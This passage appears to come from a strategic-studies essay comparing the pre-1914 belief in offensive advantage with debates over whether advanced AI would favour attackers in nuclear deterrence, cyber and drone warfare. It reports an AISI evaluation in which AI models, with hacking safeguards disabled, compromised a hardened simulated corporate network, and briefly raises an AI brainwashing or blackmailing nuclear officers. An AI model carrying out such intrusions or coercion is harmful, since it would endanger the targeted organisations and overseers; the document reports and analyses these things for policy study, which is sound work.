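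Researchers need human players to learn how leaders would respond to a rival's automation. *Algorithmic Stability*, a set of CSIS crisis games from early 2023, gave players with at least ten years' experience in national security different amounts of information about how far a rival had adopted AI. This design can isolate the effect of knowing about the rival's AI, although the players face no real consequences for their decisions.

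### Reasons automation might calm a crisis

A government can more easily choose not to retaliate when it has lost a machine but no lives. In June 2019 Iran shot down a large American surveillance drone. President Trump approved strikes in response and then called them off, saying that 150 deaths would be out of proportion to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. But Iran may also have been more willing to fire because the drone had no crew. An Iranian commander said his forces had spared a crewed American plane flying nearby. Automation might therefore lead to more small clashes, each less likely to escalate.

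Better intelligence could also prevent false alarms. SIPRI accepts that AI improves strategic warning, though it adds new weaknesses. In July 1914 a reliable system might have corrected the false reports of German mobilization that reached Russia's leaders. But accurate intelligence does not calm a government when the other side is preparing for war, and it made the German generals more anxious about Russia.

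Leaders can also keep the power to halt their machines. In 1914, a leader's power to halt a military plan depended on how far an order had gone and what his staff had prepared. Nicholas could cancel a mobilization order that had not yet been sent, but Wilhelm could not turn his army east because his staff had no train schedule for it.

Software is much easier to stop than a railway movement. One order can reach every drone at once, and nobody has to rewrite a railway timetable. A navy can also program its drones to hold their fire and return to base if they lose contact.

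But an enemy could then disarm the whole fleet by jamming it. A navy that fears this will instead program its machines to keep fighting if they lose contact, when no order from the capital can reach them. Officers make that choice in peacetime, and politicians may learn of it only when they try to stop the fighting.

Even if A halts its drones, B may not believe that it has. In 1914 an observer could see that French troops had moved back from the frontier, but nobody outside A's navy can see that its drones have new instructions, so B's machines might keep firing at them. To prove that it had stopped, A might have to withdraw its drones and leave the strait to B.

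## Belief in the offensive before 1914

Many European generals before 1914 believed that attackers had the advantage, and that an army that let its enemy attack first could therefore lose the whole war. The four years of trench warfare that followed suggest that they were mostly wrong. Some political scientists consider this belief a main cause of the First World War, but others doubt that it had much to do with Germany's decision to fight.

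### The security dilemma and the offense-defense balance

The American political scientist Robert Jervis set out the theory behind the argument in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978). The security dilemma is that many of the things a state does to protect itself make other states less safe, whereas a householder can put bars on the windows without threatening the neighbours. Britain needed a strong navy to protect its shipping, but the same navy could seize German colonies and cut off German trade. When Germany built its own fleet, Sir Edward Grey told the king that if it ever outgrew Britain's, the German army could conquer Britain. He said no British naval victory would bring Britain any nearer to Berlin. Jervis agrees that Germany built its fleet against Britain, but thinks Grey overlooked how exposed the Germans already felt.

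The severity of the dilemma depends largely on the offense-defense balance, which is how easy it is to attack and conquer compared with defending. Jervis splits this into two questions. One is how much a state must spend on defense to offset each dollar its rival spends on forces that could attack. If the answer is 50 cents and state A spends an extra $100 million, state B feels as safe as before once it has spent $50 million. A may answer with $25 million and B with $12.5 million, and the race soon dies out, with A having spent about $133 million in total and B about $67 million. If the answer is $1.20, B spends $120 million, A replies with $144 million, and the sums keep growing until one side runs out of money.

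The other question, which matters more in a crisis, is whether a state does better to attack or to wait, given the forces it already has. A state that fears war has a reason to start one if attacking is better. If waiting is better, the state and its neighbor can both strengthen their defenses without frightening anyone.

Jervis expected a belief in easy attack to have slower effects too. If wars are short, a government has to find allies and build weapons beforehand. In 1870 Napoleon III of France wrongly thought he would have plenty of time to bring Austria into his war against Prussia. Later governments made alliances in peacetime, which divided Europe into two camps.

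As evidence that such beliefs mattered in 1914, Jervis contrasts the armies, which rushed at each other, with the fleets, which stayed on the defensive because mines, submarines and coastal guns made an attack on an enemy's ports hopeless. The comparison is useful because the same governments were fighting over the same issues on land and at sea. But Jervis exaggerates when he writes that everyone understood the danger of attacking at sea. The historian Oliver Stein, in 1914-1918-online's *Armaments and War Planning in Their Political Dimensions*, explains that Admiral Tirpitz had based his plans on the British coming close to the German coast to blockade it. A German war game in 1913 does support Jervis, since the British side destroyed the German fleet when it attacked in British waters.

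### Van Evera's cult of the offensive

Van Evera used this theory in 1984 to explain why the war happened. He points out that repeating rifles, machine guns and barbed wire had made it much more dangerous to cross open ground, and that railways let defenders bring up reserves. Several wars, from the American Civil War to the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05, had shown this. Yet between 1892 and 1913 every European power adopted an offensive military doctrine. Van Evera calls the belief behind these doctrines the cult of the offensive.

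Before 1914, officers in several European armies believed in the offensive. Joffre said in 1912 that the French army "no longer knows any other law than the offensive". The British general Richard Haking wrote that attack would win "as sure as there is a sun in the heavens". Even some Belgian officers wanted their small army to attack, so that nobody would ignore it.

The French general Ferdinand Foch argued that faster guns helped the attacker. He calculated that if 2,000 men attack 1,000 and everyone fires once a minute, the attackers fire 1,000 more bullets a minute than the defenders. If everyone fires ten times a minute, the difference rises to 10,000. But the attackers still fire only twice as many bullets as the defenders, and they are walking in the open while the defenders lie behind cover. If the advance takes ten minutes, each defender gets ten shots at them with the slow rifle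 and 100 with the fast one.

Friedrich von Bernhardi, a German general and popular writer, was more careful than some of these men. He accepted that the defender was stronger in battle but thought the attacker did better in a war as a whole. A general who agreed with him could expect machine guns to kill his men in huge numbers and still want to attack.

German leaders also hoped that attacking would win them allies, or at least deter enemies. In February 1914 Jagow expected Germany's fleet to make the British hesitate to help France. As late as 3 August, Moltke was counting on Belgium to come to terms once it saw how serious the situation was, but Belgium fought and Britain entered the war on its side.

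Van Evera then lists what states tend to do when they believe attack is easy. Each of these behaviors occurred during the July crisis or in the years before it.

| What states tend to do | Example |
|---|---|
| Expand, because land looks cheap to take and existing borders look unsafe | German nationalists complained that their frontiers were too narrow to defend. |
| Mobilize or attack first | Germany planned to seize Liège before Belgium could fortify it. |
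| Fight early if the balance of power is turning against them | German generals feared Russia's growing army. |
| Present rivals with an accomplished fact | Germany hoped Austria-Hungary would crush Serbia before other powers could act. |
| Hide their plans | Sazonov tried to keep Russia's general mobilization secret. |

Van Evera argues that the incentive to move first depends on three things: how far a state can prepare in secret, how much its head start changes the ratio of forces, and how much territory the new ratio would let it take or hold. If any of these is zero, a state gains nothing by moving first. A belief that attack is easy makes the territorial gain seem larger, because even a small lead in numbers then seems enough to conquer a province.

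French conduct in July fits this explanation. Before the crisis, the French had obtained a German planning document that described "quiet measures" to prepare for mobilization. On 28 July, Joffre read a delayed telegram from the French ambassador in Berlin and concluded that the Germans had been taking such measures for at least a week. The first ones Van Evera records came on 29 July, and Germany told the French about them. France had begun its own secret preparations on 25 July. The telegram should have worried Joffre less if he trusted his army to hold the frontier against a German army with a few days' lead.

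Van Evera uses "preemptive" for mobilizations as well as attacks. His claim that the war was partly preemptive therefore depends mostly on Russia and France, which mobilized because they feared being late. The claim applies to Germany mainly because of Liège. He admits that he has to infer most of the motives because direct evidence is scarce. Some of his quotations are also weak evidence of what generals expected, since an officer who tells his soldiers that attack always wins may only be trying to give them courage.

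### Why armies preferred to attack

Jack Snyder, writing in the same issue of *International Security*, blamed the offensive plans on the interests of the officers who wrote them. knowledgeshouldbefree's *Civil-Military Relations and the Cult of the Offensive, 1914 and 1984* (2021), a blogger's summary of Snyder's article, gives his general reasons. An attacking army can follow a plan its staff prepared in peacetime, while a defending army has to respond to whatever the enemy does. The promise of a short, decisive war brings an army money and prestige, and leaves diplomats with less to do once the fighting starts. Snyder thought that officers everywhere had these preferences, but that they could act on them most easily where civilians had lost control of the army or lost its trust.

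In Germany, civilians had little part in war planning. Schlieffen's war games showed that the French could move troops by rail to stop his attack, as Joffre did in September 1914. Other games at the turn of the century showed that a small German force could hold off a French attack, which would have left most of the army free for the east. By 1912, when the staff tested a full attack on Russia, it was adding Belgian and Dutch troops to the French side and giving the German defenders unrealistically few men. So the German side lost in the west, and the staff took this as proof that Germany had to attack France first.

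French officers promoted the offensive to protect their profession. After the Dreyfus affair, in which the army wrongly convicted a Jewish officer of treason, republican governments distrusted the officer corps. They cut military service to two years and wanted reservists to do more. Both sides agreed that short-service troops could defend but not attack, so officers who wanted longer service had a reason to insist on attacking. In 1911 General Victor Michel proposed using reservists to hold a line along the Belgian border, where the Germans attacked three years later. His rivals used the new offensive doctrine to discredit the plan. The government replaced Michel with Joffre, and in 1913 France returned to three years' service.

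Russia moved from a defensive plan to an offensive one between 1910 and 1912. General Yuri Danilov of the general staff wanted to attack Germany, while General Mikhail Alekseyev and most of the regional commanders preferred to attack Austria-Hungary. No civilian had the authority to choose between them. Russia therefore planned both attacks and gave neither enough troops.

The timing of the turn to the offensive in France and Russia supports Snyder, because no new weapon had made attacking easier around 1911. However, Russia also had ordinary military reasons for the change. Its army was recovering from its defeat by Japan, and its planners knew that Germany would send most of its forces to France. Military politics better explains why Russia tried to attack two enemies at once than why it wanted to attack at all.

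Stein finds that the Germans studied the Russo-Japanese War closely. Their reading of it was biased but not absurd. They saw that the Japanese had suffered terrible losses and still won by attacking, so they bought more heavy artillery to break up defensive positions. Schlieffen concluded that attackers would have to try harder.

According to knowledgeshouldbefree, Snyder doubted that any army in 1914 thought a two-day lead would win the war. Every army assembled well back from the frontier so that a surprise attack could not overrun it. This contradicts the usual account. Jervis wrote that both sides expected whichever army moved first to break in deeply enough to disrupt the other's mobilization. Snyder is more convincing, because where an army unloads its trains is better evidence of its fears than what its generals say. He made a partial exception for Russia, which hurried because it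 wanted to stop Germany from crushing France.

### Alliances as a reason to attack

That exception is close to the main argument of Scott Sagan, another American political scientist, who replied to Van Evera and Snyder in 1986. According to knowledgeshouldbefree's *1914 Revisited* (2021), Sagan thought the alliances gave most of the powers a sound reason to plan attacks. France could not protect Russia by staying behind its own fortresses while Germany sent its army east. Russia could not save Serbia without attacking Austria-Hungary. Danilov's reasoning fits this argument well. He had little confidence in the Russian army but wanted to attack Germany because he feared that France would otherwise fall.

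Sagan saw the danger of a defensive policy in 1938 and 1939, when France's defensive army could do little for its allies in Eastern Europe. Jervis also cited interwar France as a state that could protect its allies only by attacking. But he added that France did not intend to keep its promises once Germany was strong, so a more offensive army might not have saved those allies.

Sagan disputes Van Evera's view that attacking was foolish. The German army came close to taking Paris, and Sagan blames its failure mainly on Moltke's decision to shift troops to Alsace-Lorraine. Van Evera had already argued in his 1984 article that the Germans got so far only because the French army was attacking in Lorraine. He thinks a French army on the defensive would have smashed the Germans at the frontier. Both could be right, because how well an attack works depends on what the enemy does as well as on the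 weapons of the time, and German planners had reason to expect the French to attack.

Alliances explain Germany's plan less well. Germany was supposed to protect Austria-Hungary from Russia, and the Austrians complained that a German army marching through Belgium would give them too little help. Sagan explains the plan more by particular opportunities, such as Russia's slow mobilization, the unfortified ground at Liège and the chance that Britain would stay out.

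If Sagan is right, the powers could not have escaped the danger just by learning how strong the defense was. He accepts that defensive plans would have reduced the pressure to move first in July 1914. But he thinks they would also have weakened deterrence, because each power would have been less able to punish an attack on its allies.

### Lieber's challenge

The political scientist Keir Lieber disputes the argument's premises in *The New History of World War I* (2007). He is responding to defensive realists, who think that states mainly want security and often fight because their circumstances make them afraid. Lieber argues that Germany's leaders went to war "with eyes wide open" to dominate Europe. He says they expected a long and bloody war, had no bold plan for quick victory, and did not attack out of fear that their enemies would move first.

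Much of the evidence that German officers foresaw a long war comes from the German historian Stig Förster. According to knowledgeshouldbefree's *The New History of World War I* (2021), a blog summary of Lieber's article, Förster found that Moltke's uncle came to think nobody could repeat his victory of 1870, because other countries now had railways that let them deploy as quickly as Prussia had. Later staff officers also expected that if they did not win early, the war would become one of attrition.

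The younger Moltke's actions suggest that he did expect a long war. Stein reports that he tried to build up large stocks for one and that the War Ministry stopped him. He also gave up the easier route through the Netherlands to keep the country as a trading partner. He would have had little reason to do either if he had expected the war to end in six weeks.

But others in the German leadership expected a quick victory. Stein says Schlieffen believed France could be beaten within a few weeks. War Ministry officials thought modern economies so delicate that whoever lost the first battles would give up. One general told a colleague that the army would defeat France in two weeks, then defeat Russia, then march to the Balkans to restore order. Germany also entered the war with hardly any economic preparation for a long one.

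Expecting a long war is easier to reconcile with a belief in attacking than Lieber allows. Stein finds that German officers disagreed about how long the war would last but agreed that a powerful offensive was needed, and he calls this a real cult of the offensive. For an officer who thought a long war would ruin Germany, a quick attack could seem the only hope. Even so, Lieber's evidence weakens part of Jervis's account. Jervis thought leaders accepted war because most of them expected the winner to lose little, but Moltke called for war even though he expected it to be terrible.

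Lieber points out that German officers welcomed the news of enemy mobilization because it would let Germany present the war as defensive. Their government had waited for Russia to mobilize first, which a government terrified of a surprise attack would be unlikely to do. Moltke did worry about losing time, but because Germany might miss its chance to take Liège and defeat France before Russia was ready.

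This evidence concerns Germany. It does not touch the Russian and French decisions on which Van Evera's argument about preemption mostly depends.

### Whether there was a Schlieffen Plan

Lieber's claim that Germany had no plan for a quick victory relies heavily on the work of Terence Zuber, a former American army officer. Zuber argued from 1999 onward, and at length in *Inventing the Schlieffen Plan* (2002), that the Schlieffen Plan was never a war plan. He used papers from East German archives that Western historians could not see until after 1990.

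In Zuber's view, Schlieffen wrote his memorandum of December 1905 to show the government that the army was too small. It included units that did not exist even in 1914, and the staff never tested it in a war game. Schlieffen kept it among his own papers, his daughters inherited it, and the military archives received it only in 1931. Zuber thinks the real plan was to let the French attack in Alsace-Lorraine, defeat them there, and advance through Belgium only if they did not come. After the war, generals who had lost the Battle of the Marne claimed that they had started with a perfect plan and that colleagues who had since died had spoiled it.

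Most specialists did not accept Zuber's thesis. *The Schlieffen Plan, part 3* lists Annika Mombauer, Terence Holmes, Robert Foley and Gerhard Gross among the critics, and describes a conference on the thesis in Potsdam in 2004. Mombauer objected that Zuber looked at military papers without enough regard for politics and economics. The dispute was useful because it led historians to documents that nobody had used before. Stein notes that some now speak of a "Moltke plan" to mark how much Schlieffen's successor had changed the plan.

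In 1914 Germany had a plan for a rapid attack through Belgium, whoever devised it and however much its planners doubted it would work. An army that meant to wait for the French would not have needed to seize Liège in the first days of the war. Zuber may still well be right that the 1905 memorandum was partly a request for more soldiers, and the defeated generals had a motive to embellish it.

### What the evidence supports

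Snyder answered Lieber in a published exchange, *Defensive Realism and the "New" History of World War I* (2008). His 1984 article had already answered the point about German pessimism well, because its argument did not require the generals to be confident. He had written that Schlieffen and Moltke knew that supplies might run short, that invading Belgium could bring in new enemies, and that they had too few troops. They kept their plan because they thought every alternative was worse. Warnings in early drafts disappear from later ones, although nobody had solved the problems.

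This rescues Snyder's account but makes it harder to test. If confident and gloomy generals both count as believers in the offensive, historians cannot refute the theory by finding out what the generals expected. It is safer to say that German officers were committed to attacking than that they thought attacking was easy.

The evidence for that commitment is strong, for France and Russia too, and there is reasonable evidence that the commitment added to the haste of late July. Sazonov later wrote that Germany could call up many reservists quietly, by personal notice, so Russia had to mobilize in good time to make up for it. He was defending his own conduct, but Russia's secrecy at the time suggests that he believed this.

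Van Evera's claim about expansion is weaker. He concedes that German leaders sometimes used security as an excuse. In 1910 the foreign secretary, Alfred von Kiderlen-Wächter, admitted privately that if Germany did not start a war, nobody else would. Leaders who wanted more territory for other reasons would have been glad to hear that it was easy to take and necessary for defense. In that case their ambition would have encouraged the belief rather than resulted from it.

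A false belief about who gains by attacking can be as dangerous as a true one. Snyder's *The Ideology of the Offensive* argues that military doctrine can make peace less stable even when weapons do not. Richard Ned Lebow's *What can international relations theory learn from the origins of World War I?* (2014) notes that leaders tended to exaggerate the constraints on themselves and the freedom of everyone else. A minister who said that he had to move first may have been mistaken, or may have wanted an excuse. To show that the belief mattered, a historian has to find a decision that would probably have gone differently without it, not just evidence that leaders held it. Russia's general mobilization on 30 July is a good candidate, but Germany's promise to Austria-Hungary on 5 and 6 July is a poor one, because no great power was then about to attack.

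## Whether advanced AI would favor the attacker

Many generals before 1914 misjudged whether their weapons helped the attacker. Governments now face the same question about AI, and the answer may differ between nuclear forces, computer networks and armies in the field.

A mistake would be most dangerous with nuclear forces. Nuclear powers deter one another mainly by having a secure second strike, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after a first strike. If AI took that ability away from one side, the other could attack and survive. The weaker side would then have a reason to fire its missiles before it lost them.

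### Finding submarines and mobile launchers

A missile silo stays in one place, so an enemy can aim at it. Submarines and truck-mounted launchers survive by moving and hiding, but they leave traces. A submarine makes some noise and disturbs the water, and a launcher has to leave its garrison by road. Satellites, underwater microphones and drones detect these traces, but they detect far more signals from fishing boats and ordinary trucks. AI could sort through the data faster than human analysts and combine weak signals from different sensors. It could also learn a missile unit's habits, such as which roads it uses and how long it stays in one place.

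Several specialists take the danger seriously. *More Data Is Not the Answer* (Lin, 2025) quotes the former US arms negotiator Rose Gottemoeller, who warned that sensors and data analysis may expose even moving missiles and submarines. James Johnson thinks AI could make the hunt for mobile nuclear weapons "faster, cheaper, and more effective than before".

Lin's article reviews Edward Geist's *Deterrence under Uncertainty* (2023), which argues that the hunt would still fail. Similar predictions of success have been wrong before. In 1996 the chief of staff of the US Air Force expected that it would be possible, in the first quarter of the 21st century, to find and target anything that moved on the earth's surface. That period has ended, and no air force can do this.

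Geist thinks more data will not solve the problem. Sensors fail, and enemies plant false information. A planner needs some theory of which reports to ignore, and more equally doubtful reports cannot supply one. Each new source of data also makes the calculation harder. Suppose three satellites each photograph the same 20 trucks at different times. To follow the trucks, a computer has to match each truck across the three pictures, and there are about 6 × 10^36 ways to match them all. There are fast methods for matching two pictures, but no known fast method always finds the best match for three or more.

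Lin sees this argument as limited because it concerns the hardest possible cases, and commanders may face easier ones. A program can also produce a nearly right answer instead of an exact one. That would be enough for an officer hunting tanks, but a leader planning to disarm a nuclear power needs to find almost all of its weapons.

Even a correct location soon goes out of date. A missile fired from another continent takes about half an hour to arrive. By then, a launcher driving at 40 kilometers an hour could be anywhere in a circle of about 1,250 square kilometers. The attacker would have to keep the launcher in view and redirect the missile in flight, or fire from much closer.

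### Why a disarming strike would stay unreliable

James Fearon extends these doubts to the whole attack in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a RAND collection. He notes that nuclear weapons let a state destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating that enemy's army. North Korea has less than half of South Korea's population and a tiny economy, yet the United States cannot safely invade it. For the same reason, a country that AI made much richer and better armed still could not safely invade a nuclear rival. It would first have to destroy nearly all the rival's nuclear weapons at once, or be able to shoot down nearly all that the rival fired.

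Suppose the rival has 60 submarines, launchers and hidden stores, and the attacker has a 99 percent chance of destroying each. If those chances are independent, the attacker has only a 55 percent chance of destroying all 60. With a 99.9 percent chance for each, the figure rises to 94 percent, but one surviving submarine could destroy many cities. In practice the chances are not independent, because a single mistake, such as missing a decoy that fools every sensor, could save many weapons at once.

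The attacker would also have trouble estimating its chances of success. A navy can practice trailing a submarine and an air force can test a missile, but nobody can rehearse the whole attack against the real enemy. AI might build better simulations, but Fearon thinks it would be very hard to tell whether their forecasts were better or badly misleading, because there are no earlier attacks of this kind to compare them with.

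Meanwhile the rival could respond. Fearon's chapter suggests many ways, and the table gives some of them.

| What AI might help an attacker do | How the target could respond |
|---|---|
| Find hidden weapons by combining sensor data | Build decoys, and choose routes and positions at random |
| Break into the networks that control nuclear weapons | Cut them off from outside networks (an air gap) and use printed tables of random codes |
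| Track submarines across the open ocean | Keep some in lakes such as Superior, Baikal or Qinghai |
| Shoot down ballistic missiles | Use missiles that change course, undersea drones, or bombs smuggled in beforehand |

Randomness is useful because it does not depend on outwitting the attacker. If a commander tosses a coin in a closed room to choose a route, no AI can know the result before the order goes out. Air gaps are less reliable, since some orders have to travel by radio. But even if hackers disabled a command network, the outage would be temporary, and the attacker would have to destroy the weapons before the other side repaired the network.

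Fearon admits that he has no answer to an AI that could brainwash or blackmail the officers who control nuclear weapons. He adds that, in that case, nuclear war might not be among a country's five worst problems.

Nuclear powers have responded to such threats before. Russia is developing Poseidon, a very long-range nuclear-powered torpedo, apparently in part because it fears American missile defenses. Lin points out that the defender has an advantage in this contest because it knows its own forces and can test its countermeasures on them, while the attacker has to plan without knowing what those countermeasures are. Geist expects AI to be most useful to the defender. Karadeniz (2025), in a review also titled *Deterrence under Uncertainty*, counts Geist's "fog-of-war machines", which would use AI to mislead an enemy's sensors, among the book's most inventive ideas.

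This case against a disarming strike is strong when the target country has spread out and hidden its weapons well, and Fearon limits it to such countries. It is weaker when the target has only a few submarines and launchers, and it assumes that the target can take countermeasures in time. New satellites and undersea sensors take years to build, and the target can see some of that work. But a better program for analyzing data from existing sensors could be ready in weeks, and the target might never hear of it.

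### Missile defense after a first strike

AI could help a missile defense tell warheads from decoys and choose which interceptor to fire at which target. But one warhead that gets through can destroy the center of a city, and Fearon thinks perfect defense is even less likely than a perfect first strike. Some new missiles can change course unpredictably, and cheap decoys give the defense many more objects to track.

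Fearon considers first strikes and missile defenses separately, but an imperfect first strike and an imperfect defense could work together. Suppose countries A and B each have 200 warheads and a defense that stops 90 percent of incoming warheads. If B fires all its warheads first, 20 reach A. If A fires first and destroys 95 percent of B's warheads, B has ten left, of which only one would reach A.

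A would probably still lose a city if it attacked, so it has no reason to attack in peacetime. But if A's leaders became convinced that war was coming anyway, the difference between one warhead and 20 would give them a powerful reason to strike first. B's leaders could make the same calculation. Fearon similarly thinks a planned first strike is unlikely. He sees more risk from two governments' fear of each other in an intense crisis, which he thinks better first-strike weapons would increase.

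### A test of AI hacking in December 2026

AI is already changing computer attacks. On 1 December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, announced that two OpenAI models had broken into the simulated network in its hardest hacking test so far. They succeeded in every run they completed (AISI, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, 2026).

The test network, called Zero Energy, imitates the network of a company doing sensitive research. Its defenses included three separate zones, a special workstation for administrators, and signed or encrypted internal traffic (Zorz, 2026, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*). The security company SpecterOps helped build the network, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the design. Each model began with a connection to the network but no password, and had to take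 control of the Windows computers in the research zone. In earlier tests AISI had planted a weak path for the models to find, but this time it planted none.

| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful runs | None | 11 of 11 completed | 12 of 12 |
| Median time to succeed | – | 42.6 hours | 15.4 hours |
| Median cost | – | $429 | $168 |

The models ran experiments to test their ideas and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier tests. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). AISI had spent five months building the network. As recently as April, AISI had reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish an older, weakly defended test network, succeeding in only three of ten attempts.

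The test was easier than a real attack in several ways. AISI turned off the models' safeguards against hacking. Nobody watched the network for intruders, and one Windows protection was off because it did not work well in the simulation. A router setup mistake also let the models reach internal servers without first breaking into the outer ones. But the network lacked the careless users and forgotten old computers that often let attackers into real organizations. AISI also thought that a larger budget or a human guide might improve the results.

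The results are therefore good evidence that AI can break into a well-built network that nobody is actively defending, but much weaker evidence that it could disable an enemy's command system on a chosen day while the enemy's experts are watching for attacks. Tests on real software also suggest that some targets remain hard for AI to attack. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, reports that the model solved 39 percent of the company's hard challenges, up from 17 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither model solved any in the top "Elite" class.

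### Whether defenders can repair software in time

The same AI can find flaws for the people who repair them. Whether this helps the attacker or the defender more may depend on how much of it both sides use, as Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) argue in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*. In their model, a system contains N hidden flaws. The attacker finds A of them and the defender finds and repairs D, and they search independently. The attacker can expect to be left with this many usable flaws:

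A × (N − D) / N

Suppose the system has ten flaws and both sides always put in the same effort. The middle column below follows from the formula. The right-hand column uses the same assumptions, except that the defender repairs only half of the flaws it finds.

| Flaws each side finds | Usable flaws if the defender repairs all it finds | Usable flaws if it repairs half |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.95 |
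| 2 | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 3.75 |
| 8 | 1.6 | 4.8 |
| 10 | 0 | 5 |

When both sides search only a little, they rarely find the same flaws, so extra effort by both gives the attacker more flaws to exploit. Once the defender finds most of the flaws, extra effort by both leaves the attacker with fewer. Garfinkel and Dafoe find the same pattern in ground war. A small defending army leaves gaps that an attacker can break through, while a larger one can cover the whole front. France did not extend the Maginot Line along its border with Belgium, probably in part because of the cost, and Germany exploited the gap in 1940.

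The model assumes that nobody adds new flaws, but programmers, and now AI, write new code every day. If both sides use similar AI tools, the defender could benefit, because both will tend to find the same flaws and the defender will repair more of those the attacker has found.

The right-hand column shows that if defenders fix only half of what they find, more searching helps the attacker at every level. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) similarly objects that the result helps defenders only if companies invest in defense. According to *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, power and water systems often go unrepaired for years because some have to run without interruption and others use software whose maker has gone out of business.

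Defenders have recently been fixing software at record speed. In early November 2026, the head of the NCSC said that large technology companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update. In October alone, programmers had fixed more than a thousand flaws in the kernel of Linux, the operating system on most of the world's servers. Martin (2026) reports in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that experts had not yet seen a matching rise in attacks.

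Three weeks later the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI. But none of the weaknesses the attackers used was new, Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*. That fits the right-hand column better than the middle one, because victims seem to be failing to fix problems that somebody already understands. In *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, Martin (2026) reports that an NCSC official warned in September that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can. An attacker loses little if its AI crashes somebody else's computers, but a hospital cannot let an AI experiment with its own computers.

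If this continues, armed forces with money and skilled staff may become harder to hack while local utilities stay exposed. A rival could then cause blackouts without weakening the armed forces that would retaliate, so it would have a way to punish a country but little reason to strike first. Railways and ports are an exception, because an attack on them could delay troop movements, and even in 1914 a delay of a few days worried the generals.

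### Software flaws that expire

A zero-day is a software flaw that an attacker knows about but the software's maker does not. Stuxnet, the program the United States and Israel used to damage Iran's Natanz nuclear plant, exploited four zero-days in Windows.

Strategists sometimes call a vulnerable missile a use-it-or-lose-it weapon, because the enemy might destroy it. A zero-day exploit is also use-it-or-lose-it, because it stops working once the target repairs the flaw it relies on. The target may do this in a routine update, without knowing that anyone planned to attack. The owner also cannot display the exploit to deter an enemy, because the enemy would then look for the flaw and repair it.

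Faster repairs shorten the life of weapons that depend on unrepaired flaws. Suppose an attack needs four flaws, and the target has a 2 percent chance of repairing each one in any month. After six months, there is a 62 percent chance that the attack still works. If AI raises the monthly chance of repair to 20 percent, the chance that the attack still works after six months falls below 0.5 percent.

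Moltke's opening at Liège would also have expired, and he could use it only by starting a war. A hacker can instead use the flaw to break in during peacetime, leave a hidden program that lets him return, and wait. In February 2024 American agencies said that Chinese hackers they call Volt Typhoon had done this in networks that run essential services and had kept their access to some for at least five years, which China denies.

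Expiring flaws therefore push states mainly toward early, secret intrusion. This is much less dangerous than pressure to start a war, but it could make a later crisis worse. A government that found foreign programs in its power grid during a confrontation could not easily tell spying from the first stage of an attack. If it did not find them, it might refuse to back down without knowing how vulnerable it was. Rendall and colleagues warn that two countries could go to war in this way, each believing it had a good chance of winning.

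The pressure to act at once could also return during the crisis. If the target began to clean out its networks, the intruder might have only days to use access that had taken years to gain. Whether it would start a war for that reason would depend on how much it expected the attack to achieve. Hacking could delay or confuse an enemy's forces for a time, so it would be worth most to a government whose own forces were ready to move.

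Fearon thinks hacking might even make governments slightly more cautious. If both sides have broken into each other's systems, neither can be confident that a complicated operation will work, because a general would not know whether the enemy had tampered with his networks until something failed. Fearon makes one exception. A country whose AI could find every intruder in its own systems and still blind the enemy could have a large advantage in a conventional war, at least for a short time.

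### Drones and conventional war

Fearon guesses that AI would favor the defender on land. Soldiers have to cross open ground to take territory, and better sensors and more accurate weapons make that more dangerous. This is how drones have helped defenders stop Russian advances in Ukraine. But drones also helped Azerbaijan retake much of Nagorno-Karabakh from Armenian forces in 2020. Azerbaijan had adopted them earlier than its enemy, so its success may be better evidence of the value of adopting a weapon first than of whether drones favor attack or defense. Garfinkel and Dafoe think drone swarms might follow the same pattern as software flaws, helping the attacker when there are few drones and the defender when there are many.

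Unlike an invasion, a surprise attack on a base does not require the attacker to hold any ground. In June 2025 Ukraine smuggled small drones deep into Russia and used them to damage nuclear-capable bombers at airfields. Fearon cites the attack as evidence that a country could smuggle in nuclear bombs if missile defenses improved. The attack is also evidence against relying on bombers parked in the open.

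The same problem exists in the western Pacific, where Chinese missiles already threaten American bases and ships. Fearon thinks AI that chose targets faster and more accurately could help China disable American forces at the start of an attack on Taiwan. Washington would then have a reason to strike the missiles first if it expected such an attack. This kind of first-move advantage is more plausible than a nuclear one, because either side could gain from striking first without destroying all of the other's forces. Fearon proposes making American forces in the region more mobile and harder to find.

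### A false belief in a disarming strike

Fearon concludes that AGI is unlikely to end any major power's vulnerability to nuclear attack, so nobody should race or attack out of fear that it will. Two other contributors to the same RAND collection reply that governments act on what they believe. Karl Mueller points out that even if a disarming strike is unrealistic, fear that a rival will soon be able to carry one out could lead a state to attack. Miles Brundage, formerly a policy researcher at OpenAI, thinks such a state might feel an overwhelming "imperative to strike first".

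A government could overestimate its own power and attack because it thinks it can disarm its rival. The doubts Fearon raises make this somewhat less likely, because they would occur to the attacker's own officers. The officers would have no successful trial to point to, and if they were wrong, their cities would be destroyed within the hour. Still, leaders who had seen an AI solve many other hard problems might trust it on this one because nobody could check its answer.

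A government could also overestimate its rival's power and attack because it expects to lose its own deterrent. Fearon's reassurance is more useful in this case. A country that fears for its missiles can hide more of them, which is far safer than attacking a rival that can still retaliate. If it did use force, it would more plausibly attack the rival's data centers than the rival's nuclear arsenal.

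Mueller and Brundage are right that the danger does not depend on whether the technology works, but a frightened government would probably try to protect its weapons before attacking anyone. In a crisis it might send its launchers out of their garrisons and its submarines to sea, or let officers fire without waiting for orders from the capital. It might also rely more on automated warning and response. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* argues that the less confident states are in their second strike, the more likely they are to use AI in ways that let a conflict escalate at machine speed.

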